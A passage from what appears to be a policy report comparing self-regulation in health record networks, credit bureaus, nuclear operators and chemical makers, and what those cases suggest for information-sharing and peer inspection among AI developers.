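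In March one defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, settled. Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records* quotes GuardDog's admission that it had intended to manage patients' care, "but that did not happen". Instead it had collected and summarised records for law firms, which it had obtained "by asserting a treatment purpose". A predecessor company had supplied law firms with records since 2022. By 2 April the court had permanently barred GuardDog from both frameworks, according to Epic (2026). GuardDog had to delete the records it had obtained but paid no damages.

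GuardDog also stated that it "understood and believed" that Health Gorilla was aware of its business. That does not prove that Health Gorilla knew, and GuardDog soon undercut the statement in a joint press release with Health Gorilla. In it, GuardDog's co-owner said that the company had always described its services as treatment, "and they were", and that patients had signed authorisations. Her account is hard to reconcile with an admission that the planned care never happened. Health Gorilla says GuardDog made the same claim about treatment in 21 recorded meetings.

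Epic accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving more than 100,000 records, but dropped its claims in June, when SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them, according to *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026). In August the federal panel ordered the transfer of related lawsuits. The Sequoia Project's summary lists Epic's own case as pending, with the GuardDog injunction and the SelfRx dismissal as its only outcomes so far.

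### Why not use the network's own procedure?

The defendants' main argument, reported in MLex's *Health Gorilla, others push for dismissal of US case over health records* (2026), is that Epic and the other plaintiffs sued "before exhausting the mandatory dispute resolution process that their own contracts require". In February, Keeler thought this argument was extremely strong and the likely replies somewhat strained. He noted that it could lead the court to dismiss the case and send the dispute back to the networks.

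After the GuardDog settlement, Keeler argued that Epic had strengthened its position, because the agreed judgment refers to "immediate and irreparable injury", which is close to the exception's wording. But GuardDog agreed to that wording to leave the case, so its consent is weak evidence that the dispute with Health Gorilla was urgent when Epic filed suit.

Epic had practical reasons to prefer a court, whatever its contracts required. In 2024 Carequality could not order Particle's first customer to delete the records it had taken, so it ordered Particle to demand the deletion and pass on the customer's written assurance that it was done. A court can order such a customer directly to delete records and punish it for disobeying. It can also award damages, compel the other side to hand over documents, and bind people and shell companies that never signed a network agreement. The alleged scheme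 used both Carequality and TEFCA, so Epic might otherwise have had to go through two dispute procedures.

The court was also faster in one instance, issuing a permanent order against GuardDog less than three months after Epic sued, about half the time Carequality took to decide on Particle. But GuardDog had stopped contesting the suit, and the case against the defendants who contested the claims is still pending.

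Health Gorilla offers a less flattering explanation, saying that Epic turned a governance dispute into a "smear campaign" when it could have resolved the matter privately. Carequality's procedure is confidential, so a lawsuit did more damage to Health Gorilla's reputation, and the two companies compete to connect healthcare firms to the same frameworks. Epic had also learned in 2024 that the procedure could impose duties on the member that complained. But the GuardDog admissions show that at least one accusation had substance, and the four other plaintiffs include health systems that do not sell record software.

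The networks failed mainly at the earlier step of detecting misuse. GuardDog and its predecessor supplied law firms with records for several years. In both disputes, a member made the public accusations after noticing odd patterns in its own traffic. Carequality announced new monitoring and auditing after the Particle decision, but RavillaMed allegedly took its 27,000 records the following year. In the compliance condition, p was low, and the chance to re-enter under another name also reduced L.

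### How medical records reach chatbots

AI developers now use these records too. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets Americans connect their medical records through an intermediary called b.well. Anthropic began offering Claude users a similar connection through HealthEx. Users of these products request their own records, so nobody has to claim to be treating them.

An intermediary can obtain the records in two ways. The patient can log in to her hospital's website and authorise a transfer through an interface that federal rules require record software to provide. This route does not require network membership. Or the intermediary can send an "individual access" request across the networks, which can search many providers at once.

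CMS's *Health Gorilla*, a page on the website of the agency that runs Medicare, describes how Health Gorilla handles the second kind of request when it comes from a health app. The company first confirms that an approved verifier, currently either CLEAR or ID.me, has checked the patient's identity to a federal standard. It then checks the requester and the purpose, searches the national networks, and combines what it finds into one record. The company says it logs every step. The identity check gives the hospital better evidence than a bare claim of treatment, because a separate company has confirmed who is asking.

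Under TEFCA's terms, a firm that offers individual access must obtain the patient's consent, protect her data and delete it if she asks. The terms bind only the firms that have accepted them, which may include the intermediary but not the AI developer behind the app. Once a patient tells the intermediary to pass her records to a chatbot, the developer's duties come mainly from its contract with the intermediary, its own privacy policy and consumer protection law. HIPAA generally does not cover a consumer app that a patient chooses for herself.

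A network could still put pressure on an AI developer by suspending its intermediary. The developer would get no records by that route until it found another intermediary, but transfers from hospital websites could continue. A company that sells a general-purpose model would lose one feature. The networks police the use of records, so they would also have little basis for acting against a developer that had skipped its tests for dangerous capabilities.

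### A coalition that controls no access

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) tried to set standards for medical AI but had nothing comparable to withhold. Health systems, universities and technology companies started it in 2021. Early participants included Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Johns Hopkins, Google and Microsoft, and by 2025 it had about 3,000 member organisations. It has written guidance on testing medical AI and a standard "model card", a short document in which a developer describes what its product does, how it performs and where it may fail.

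CHAI's most ambitious plan was a national network of assurance laboratories. A developer of sepsis-detection software, for example, would send it to an independent laboratory, which would test it on patient data the developer had not used. Hospitals could then compare products without running their own trials. In 2024 CHAI published a draft framework for certifying the laboratories, including rules on conflicts of interest.

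Republican members of Congress objected to the plan, saying that large health systems and technology companies might judge products that competed with their own. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health, said publicly that CHAI did not speak for the government, and officials accused it of favouring big companies over startups. CHAI replied that its members included many startups and small health providers, and that it was not trying to be a regulator.

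The membership figures support part of that reply, but a count of members doesn't show who has the most influence over the standards. Small firms also have reason to worry whatever anyone's motives are, because a test that costs every developer the same amount takes a much larger share of a startup's budget than of Google's.

Testing by the laboratories never became mandatory for medical AI. CHAI moved towards voluntary guidance and a looser arrangement with firms that offer testing services. A developer that ignores CHAI's standards can still sell to any hospital willing to buy, and a member that leaves loses little more than its place in the discussions. CHAI therefore had no power to keep anyone out of the market, though some suspected that established firms were using it to control entry.

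CHAI has since gained a partner with more leverage, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025 the two published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. Hospitals value accreditation partly because it helps them qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The guidance is voluntary, but if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to demand that the companies selling them AI comply.

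## Credit bureaus: members must supply data to receive it

Carequality expects members of its health record network to share records as well as request them, but it sets no fixed ratio between the two. Credit bureaus have a stricter version of this arrangement. A bureau collects records of who has borrowed money and whether they repaid it, and lenders check those records before they lend. Under a reciprocity rule in Britain's industry code, a lender can see only the kind of data it supplies. A lender that stops contributing can no longer check what its applicants owe elsewhere.

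### Why lenders help their rivals

A lender's records of its customers are valuable partly because rivals don't have them. If rivals could see which customers always pay on time, they could offer those customers a better deal. A lender gives up some of this advantage by sharing its records, so it shares them only if it gets something worth more in return.

As an invented example, suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year for small loans. 90,000 applicants would repay and earn it £200 each, while 10,000 would default and cost it £1,500 each. If it cannot tell them apart and lends to everyone, it earns £18 million from the first group and loses £15 million on the second, for a profit of £3 million. With other lenders' records, it turns away 6,000 of the defaulters and mistakenly rejects 4,500 good customers, and its profit rises to £11.1 million. Access to those records is therefore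 worth £8.1 million a year. Even if sharing its own records lets rivals win customers worth £3 million, the lender should still join.

Staying out of the bureau costs a lender more as others join, because applicants whom the members turn away will try the one lender that cannot see their history. An extra 5,000 defaulters would cost the outsider another £7.5 million and turn its £3 million profit into a £4.5 million loss.

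Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2022), in *How voluntary information sharing systems form*, found this pressure in real lending. They studied the introduction of PayNet, an American bureau that records loans to businesses. Lenders joined at different times, so the researchers could compare members with lenders that had not yet joined. When deciding whether to join, lenders weighed the chance to enter new markets against greater competition for their existing borrowers. Those that held out lost borrowers to members, which eventually compelled them to join. Credit became easier to get only for high-quality borrowers, and only in markets where more lenders had joined.

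An earlier paper from the same project, *Economics of Voluntary Information Sharing*, reports that lenders delayed joining where their private knowledge of borrowers protected them from competition. *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization*, a 2016 draft from the project, shows that lenders changed the markets they specialised in when other members shared data, but only after joining. Small lenders accounted for most of the expansion into new places and industries. Lenders chose when to join, so some may have been planning to expand anyway. But such plans alone would not easily explain why lenders responded to other firms' data only after joining.

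A laboratory experiment can remove this problem because the experimenter sets the conditions. In *The Emergence of Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, Brown and Zehnder (2008) created an experimental credit market in which lenders could choose to share information about borrowers, at the risk of losing market power to competitors. They varied how much lenders knew about borrowers and how strongly lenders competed. Lenders shared significantly more often when they had trouble telling good borrowers from bad ones. Competition reduced sharing, but its effect seemed secondary.

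In an earlier experiment, *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment* (2007), Brown and Zehnder found that borrowers repaid more often when lenders shared information, because they expected a good record to help them get credit later. The effect was substantial when nobody could force borrowers to repay and they were unlikely to deal with the same lender again. Sharing mattered less when they could return to the same lender, because they already repaid to keep its goodwill.

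### What British lenders exchange

British lenders, trade associations and regulators discussed common rules during the 1990s, and in 1998 the finance industry set up the Steering Committee on Reciprocity (SCOR) to write and administer them. The 2018 version of the rules, the *Principles of Reciprocity*, covers the main shared databases of consumer and business credit and divides the data into three levels. Default data cover accounts where the lender considers that its relationship with the customer has broken down. Delinquent data cover accounts at least three months in arrears. Positive data cover everything else, including the accounts of customers who pay on time.

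| Lender's position | What it supplies | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Full subscriber | Positive, delinquent and default data, usually monthly | All three levels |
| Default-only subscriber | Default data | Default data; banks may also see delinquent data |
| New subscriber | Nothing yet, but a contract to supply data within three months of first use | The level it has promised to supply |
| Non-subscriber | Nothing | Nothing, unless SCOR agrees in writing |

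The rule generally applies to each product separately. A bank that shares data on its mortgages but not its credit cards cannot use other members' data to judge a credit card application. Otherwise, a bank could contribute its least valuable records and receive everyone else's best ones.

The *Principles* also restrict what lenders may do with the data. Suppose a woman applies for a credit card, and the bureau's file shows a large balance on a rival's card. The lender may use that information to decide whether she can afford more debt, but not to offer her a balance transfer from the rival's card. It also may not search the database for promising new customers, although it may use the data to remove people in financial difficulty from a mailing list it already has. These limits make joining less risky for a lender, because rivals are less likely to use its records to poach its customers.

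Members can sometimes receive data before they supply all of their own. A bank could use certain scores across all its products if a senior executive committed in writing to share its current account data, which the code expected it to do within five years. After a merger, a group that had shared all its card data could keep its access for up to two years while the rest of the new company started doing the same. Lenders need time to change their computer systems, but a member could benefit from the exchange for up to five years before its rivals received the data it had promised.

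### Who checks, and what happens to a cheat

Bureaus can easily tell when a monthly file has not arrived. If a new subscriber fails to send its data, the bureau may restrict or suspend the subscriber's access without asking SCOR. The chances of detection and punishment, p and q in the compliance condition, can therefore both be high for this kind of breach. The bureau also has a commercial reason to act, since a fuller database is easier to sell.

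Misuse is harder to catch because a lender may keep the raw data on its own systems, where the bureau cannot see how the lender's marketing department uses them. The *Principles* rely mainly on lenders to audit themselves and on their chief executives to confirm compliance "from time to time". Bureaus must write the rules into their contracts with lenders, and those contracts should include a right to audit. But if an audit led to a lender's suspension, the bureau would lose a customer.

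A complaint to SCOR about a lender goes through several stages:

1. SCOR's chair sends the complaint to the lender, which has 28 days to reply in writing.
2. If the reply does not settle the matter, a full meeting of SCOR considers the evidence.
3. If SCOR believes that the lender has broken the rules, the chair writes to its chief executive, who has 14 days to respond.
4. If the dispute continues, mediation begins, with the bureau taking part.
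5. If mediation fails, SCOR may ask the bureau to enforce its contract, "as a very last resort".

SCOR can only make recommendations to the bodies it represents, and cannot itself fine anyone or cut off access. Its secretary keeps a file on each complaint, but the files are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often a complaint led a bureau to suspend a lender. The threat of suspension may have worked so well that nobody needed to carry it out, or lenders may have known that mediation would always come first.

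### What the regulator found

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders and credit bureaus, began studying the market in 2019. Its *Credit Information Market Study* (2023) found that the market was highly concentrated and hard to enter, and that many consumers did not understand their credit records. It also found evidence of poor coverage, quality and consistency in the data. The *Principles* recommended that lenders supply every bureau but allowed them to supply only one, so reciprocity at one bureau did not fill the gaps at another.

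According to the FCA's *Credit reporting* page, SCOR was "ineffective at driving forward change" and at representing a range of views, putting consumers' interests first and acting transparently. This was partly because its constitution let any trade association, industry body or main bureau on the committee block a change to the *Principles*. The 2018 membership list contains no consumer group, although inaccurate records harm consumers.

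The FCA called for a more representative industry body and set up an Interim Working Group of lenders, bureaus and consumer representatives to design it. The group's *Report One* (2024) credited SCOR with achieving much despite a narrow remit and limited resources. But the group wanted the successor to have "some teeth". It also left reciprocity out of the new body's objectives, because the old system had other ways of sharing data and the future of reciprocity was in question.

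### A successor with a stronger contract

The Interim Working Group's *Final Report* (2025) rejected as too weak a "comply or explain" code, which lets a firm depart from a rule if it gives its reasons. It recommended that the new body sign a contract directly with every firm that supplies or uses the shared data. Each firm would receive an identification number and appear on a public register, which bureaus would check before providing data. If a firm broke the rules, the body could end the firm's subscription and require the bureaus to stop providing it with data.

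This design transfers the decision from the bureaus, which earn money from the offender, to a body that does not sell data. It also covers telecoms, water and energy companies, which use credit records but are largely outside the FCA's remit. The body would still investigate mostly when firms reported themselves or their peers, so the change raises the chance of punishment more than that of detection. The working group suggested reviewing after three years whether the body also needed powers from Parliament.

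The FCA (2025) backed the plan in its July 2025 reply and said it would consider further regulatory involvement if the body could not carry out its assigned reforms. By then the organisers had incorporated the body as the Credit Information Governance Body (CIGB). It was in place by February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on approach to implementing remedies from credit information market* (2026).

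Smaller lenders have worried about what they are joining. In *Paving the way*, written for a trade association of such lenders, Wassell advises them to study the subscription agreement's enforcement terms before they commit and to estimate the fees. In *The Credit Information Governance Body (CIGB)*, his colleague Donovan says that the largest lenders and bureaus have historically shaped the governance of credit data, and that the new body will have to reflect the whole market. The working group proposed exempting many small subscribers from fees. But a small lender can hardly refuse the contract if that means losing the data, so it has little bargaining power even when the terms are reasonable.

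The FCA has also proposed to replace reciprocity with a legal duty for much of the data supply. The consultation paper in its *Credit Information Market Study* (2026) proposes requiring firms in the credit and mortgage markets to report to designated bureaus. The consultation closed on 1 May 2026. If the FCA adopts the rule, reciprocity will matter mainly for firms and data the rule does not cover. After more than 25 years, the exchange's databases were large but not complete or consistent enough to satisfy the regulator.

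### Voluntary supply and legal duties in the United States

American law generally lets lenders decide whether to give data to consumer credit bureaus. The three largest bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, also sell reports to many businesses that supply no data, as long as the buyer has a legally permitted purpose. Lenders still contribute, partly because customers are more likely to repay a debt that will appear on their credit record.

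The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes duties on firms that choose to supply data. A firm may not report information that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. It must correct errors it discovers and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. A consumer can sue a firm that fails to investigate a dispute forwarded by a bureau, but only public authorities can enforce the basic duty to report accurately. A firm can avoid all these duties by supplying nothing, so stricter accuracy rules may lead firms to supply less data.

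Outside pressure changed the bureaus' rules in 2015. New York's attorney general settled with the three bureaus in March, and those of 31 other states followed in May. The bureaus agreed to wait 180 days before adding a medical debt to a consumer's record, which gave insurers time to pay, and to remove debts that insurers later paid. They stopped accepting debts that did not come from a contract or an agreement to pay, such as parking fines. They also had to assign trained staff to difficult disputes and keep a list of problem suppliers that the states could see on request.

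The bureaus then tightened their standards for public records, requiring enough personal details to match each record to the right person. They removed civil court judgments from credit reports in July 2017 because the judgments did not meet the standard, and removed the remaining tax liens by April 2018. The bureaus could have made these changes years earlier. Lenders and debt collectors had little reason to demand them, because the people harmed by a wrongly matched judgment or a medical debt reported too soon were not members of the exchange.

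### Reciprocity and accuracy

A reciprocity rule gives a lender a reason to supply its data but much less reason to make sure the data is accurate. The lender has its own records, so it does not need the bureau's copy. If it wrongly reports that a customer missed a payment, the mistake counts against her when she next applies for credit, and rivals may turn away a good borrower. The lender that made the mistake may even gain, because its customer will find it harder to leave.

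Some lenders have manipulated the data they had to share. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2017) examines Argentine banks that had to disclose their borrower ratings to competitors through a public registry. Before the disclosure, banks downgraded good borrowers about whom they had favourable private information, which made those borrowers less attractive to rivals. They also upgraded some weak borrowers who owed money to several banks, so that the other banks would not rush to call in their loans. The law compelled these banks to share, but a bank under a reciprocity rule would have the same motives.

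Honest mistakes are common too. In 2012 the American FTC reported on 1,001 consumers who had checked their files at all three large bureaus. About one in five had at least one report corrected after disputing it, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for credit. The American bureaus do not run a strict reciprocity rule, so these figures don't measure how well such a rule works, but they show that errors affecting borrowers can persist even after lenders have supplied data on a huge scale for decades.

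The exchange reveals even less about whether members behave well. A lender could send perfect data every month and still mislead its customers about interest rates. A group can also make access to data depend on following other rules, as the British code does with its ban on poaching. But to enforce those rules, it needs an inspector and a willingness to punish, just as it would if members shared no data.

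### What AI developers could exchange

Frontier developers hold several things that their rivals want. The most valuable are model weights and training methods, but a developer that shared them would give away its main advantage and make dangerous capabilities easier to steal. Computing power is also scarce, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it to other developers. Those three companies can therefore set terms for their customers, as Visa does, but a reciprocity rule needs members that each hold part of something they all use.

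Threat information fits this description better. If one developer bans a group for using its model to write malicious software, the group can open an account with another developer, much as a borrower who defaults with one lender can apply to another. Each developer sees only the attacks on its own models, though members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some of this information voluntarily.

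A lender needs its rivals' records more than a developer needs its rivals' warnings, because a lender that misses a bad borrower loses its own money. When a developer misses a malicious user, it may suffer bad publicity or a lawsuit, but most of the harm usually falls on the user's victims. The developer can also often find the same weakness through its own testing or from outside researchers. A large developer sees more attacks than a small one, so it would give more warnings than it received. The American business lenders whose private information protected them best were also slow to join a credit bureau. Warnings about rivals copying a model are an exception, because the copied company bears the loss itself. But a threat to withhold those warnings would protect trade secrets more directly than the public.

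The exchange would also be hard to police. A bureau knows roughly how many accounts a bank has and can tell when some are missing, but nobody outside a developer knows how many attacks it has discovered. A developer could therefore report a few trivial attacks each month and withhold the rest. A rule based on the number of reports would reward padding of the kind Epic alleged when it said companies had filled the health networks with useless documents.

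Safety test results would be easier to count. Every member can see when a rival releases a model, so if a rule required one report per release, a missing report would be obvious. The reports would have to be useful enough that members would follow the rule to get them, but members can already run many tests on a released model themselves. They would gain more from information that outsiders cannot observe, such as failures during training, how the developer fixed them, and how the model behaved without its safeguards. A developer would also find the worst of this information easiest to leave out, and its rivals would need access to its internal records to notice.

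## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: two codes written after disasters

American nuclear operators let staff from other companies examine their internal records, and AI developers would need the same kind of access to check one another's safety reports. The operators began doing this after a reactor core at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted in March 1979. American chemical makers wrote their code, Responsible Care, after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Both industries feared that the public would blame every company for one company's accident. Inspectors, an insurer and a regulator backed the nuclear code, while Responsible Care at first relied on chemical makers to assess themselves.

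### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its board consists mainly of the utilities' chief executives.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its report.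 It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering, training and how the plant corrected its mistakes.

INPO shows its evaluation results only to utilities' chief executives and site managers, and passes useful lessons to other plants without naming the site. But Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. One utility executive said that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately".

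INPO can do more than embarrass people, because it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, about serious problems at particular plants. The two meet four times a year, and the NRC can fine an operator or close its reactor.

The operator's insurer may also read the reports. By 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, required at least one utility to provide its INPO evaluations as a condition of insurance. Federal rules require operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site to stabilise and clean up their own property after an accident. NEIL is now the only company that sells this insurance, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, so an operator that lost NEIL's cover could not meet a condition of its licence.

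In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book based on more than a hundred interviews, Rees credits INPO with a major part in transforming the safety of American reactors. The title describes the operators' position after Three Mile Island, when another bad accident at any plant could have ruined them all. King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why INPO might succeed where the chemical makers struggled. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC stood behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

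The case for INPO rests on one industry's history. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and an account from inside the industry is not enough to separate the effect of those rules from INPO's. There were also no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the effect of such a programme is hard to identify in a concentrated industry because nearly all firms tend to adopt it at the same time.

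A strong industry body may also tempt a regulator to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the campaigning group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO picked the harshest remarks it could find, so the report is a poor measure of how safe the plants were. But operators would take INPO's warnings much less seriously if they thought the NRC would never act on them.

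### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its president sent the NRC a letter from INPO that sets out what INPO had told the company and when (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the company's leaders that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and put the plant in category 5, the lowest. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". Everett's team responded defensively, so Pate sent a special letter, then sent a small team to check on progress, and then met Everett and Austin privately. The NRC raised similar concerns, and its chairman met Everett in November 1986. By then, INPO's inspectors had seen some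 improvement and moved the plant up to category 4.

Conditions in the control room were worse than either body knew. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to management and, when nothing improved, to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In later interviews, witnesses told the company that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that there had been video games and rubber-band fights.

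The shutdown did not immediately change the executives' minds. They blamed the trouble mainly on the plant, not the head office, but the NRC rejected that account. In August INPO told a committee of the company's board that any improvements were unlikely to last because top management's approach had not changed. In September INPO put the plant back in category 5. When INPO presented further problems in October, Everett asked in effect why it was telling him this when the company had just reorganised. The company also resisted letting INPO read its interviews about the sleeping operators until Pate insisted.

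On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the chairman of the board committee. He said that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for the failure. He urged the board to bring in enough senior people from outside to change the company's culture. He also asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's most senior officials, and he supplied a copy for every director.

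Less than three weeks later Austin told the NRC that management accepted full responsibility. The company had hired 29 people from outside and was looking for another outsider to lead its nuclear business. Everett and Austin both left their posts that year.

INPO detected the bad management early, though not the sleeping operators, so p in the compliance condition was fairly high. But for more than two years INPO's main penalty was embarrassment, which Everett could bear. The heavier penalty came from the NRC, which acted on information from six contractors. INPO was most useful after the shutdown, when it pressed directors to replace leaders who were unlikely to recommend their own removal. By then the directors had a closed plant and a sceptical regulator, so INPO's letter was much harder to ignore than the one Everett had received two years earlier.

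### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Corrosion had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure, which it was not designed to do. Workers found the hole by chance while repairing cracks in a nozzle, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the US Department of Energy. The lining held and there was no accident, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the corrosion as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

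There had been plenty of warning signs. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water, had built up on the vessel lid and air cooler fins, and acid and corroded metal particles had clogged filters. The NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for crack inspections. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the agency, the plant and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, agreed to keep the plant closed until it had replaced the lid and made changes to put safety first. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to the agency's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

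One of INPO's main jobs is to spread lessons from one plant to another, so the task force's criticism of the industry applies partly to INPO. Peer inspectors and a government agency can both miss the same problem, especially if both are used to seeing it. AI developers that inspected one another would also face this risk, since they use many of the same methods and might overlook the same problems.

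### What reactor owners pay for someone else's accident

American reactor owners also belong to a liability pool. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear companies could owe the public after an accident, and in 1975 Congress added a layer of cover that all of them fund together. The payments now work as follows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

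1. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, which pays first.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. If that is still not enough, each owes up to 5 per cent more, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress decides whether and how to pay for any damage above the total, which is about $16.3 billion.

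Suppose an accident at one plant does $10 billion of damage to the public. The plant's own insurer pays $500 million, which leaves $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company with ten reactors on the other side of the country therefore owes $1 billion. The law limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take a little over four years.

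| Damage to the public | Plant's own insurance pays | Owner of each reactor in the pool pays | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | About $3.7 billion |

The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share per reactor as everyone else. If it has only one reactor and prevents another $1 billion in damage that the pool would have covered, it saves about $10.5 million. The pool therefore gives an owner little reason to be careful with its own reactor, compared with the risk of losing the reactor.

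The pool gives each owner a reason to watch the others, but only a small one. If the chance of an accident that exhausts the pool were one in a thousand each year (an invented figure), the expected cost to the owner of one reactor would be about $166,000 a year. By comparison, the average premium for the first $500 million of cover at a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC. All the owners together would gain much more from preventing the accident, but each would prefer that the others did the inspecting. A body like INPO solves this by making them all pay for one set of inspectors.

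The timing also suggests that pooling did not produce the caution. When the core melted at Three Mile Island, the shared layer already existed, although the maximum charge was only $5 million per reactor, and the utilities had not set up peer inspection. They founded INPO after that accident, which never reached the shared layer because private insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million. No American accident since has gone beyond the first layer either, so no owner has ever had to pay for another's accident. At Peach Bottom, too, the pressure on the company came from a closed reactor rather than a bill from the pool.

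The maximum charge is now 33 times what it was in 1979, without adjusting for inflation, so owners may take it more seriously. NEIL probably influences how they run their plants more than the charge does. It pays for damage to the operator's own site, which at Three Mile Island included a ruined reactor, and it has received INPO's findings on at least some of the plants it insures. An insurer with a large sum at risk and an inspector's report can refuse cover or demand repairs before an accident. On this evidence, inspection and the power to close a plant had most of the effect, and insurance added to it when the insurer could see the inspection results.

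Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy because it protects companies from the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Price-Anderson would limit liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, to $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid. After a severe release, owners must give up most of their legal defences, and a bankrupt company could not pay $16 billion by itself. The pool is better designed to compensate victims than to prevent accidents.

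### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in the United States in 1989. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Every member of the association had to accept the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

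The codes covered how members managed pollution but set no targets for cutting it. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but King and Lenox note that it could do so by phasing out a solvent, redesigning a factory or using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but when King and Lenox published their study in 2000 it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

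King and Lenox measured the results using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They followed 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members.

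When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies, membership had no significant effect. This test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. It also shows how easily a code can be credited with an industry-wide trend, since the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in those years and members could truthfully report large reductions that the programme had not caused.

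Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce, and better if they join because they were going to reduce it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the factory they were measuring. Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a factory in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, including its factory in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership.

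Their published study covered 3,278 factories from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with a similar factory outside the programme. The average factory was reducing its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect in most of its tests and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some measures of air pollution relative to factory size. The method also fails if a company develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and uses it in Louisiana too. The size of the increase is therefore doubtful, but none of the average results showed that the programme had led members to cut pollution.

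Membership may have increased pollution by reducing the pressure on companies to clean up. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. The programme apparently protected the industry's reputation, which was one of its aims, whether or not it changed emissions.

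### Responsible Care and accidents

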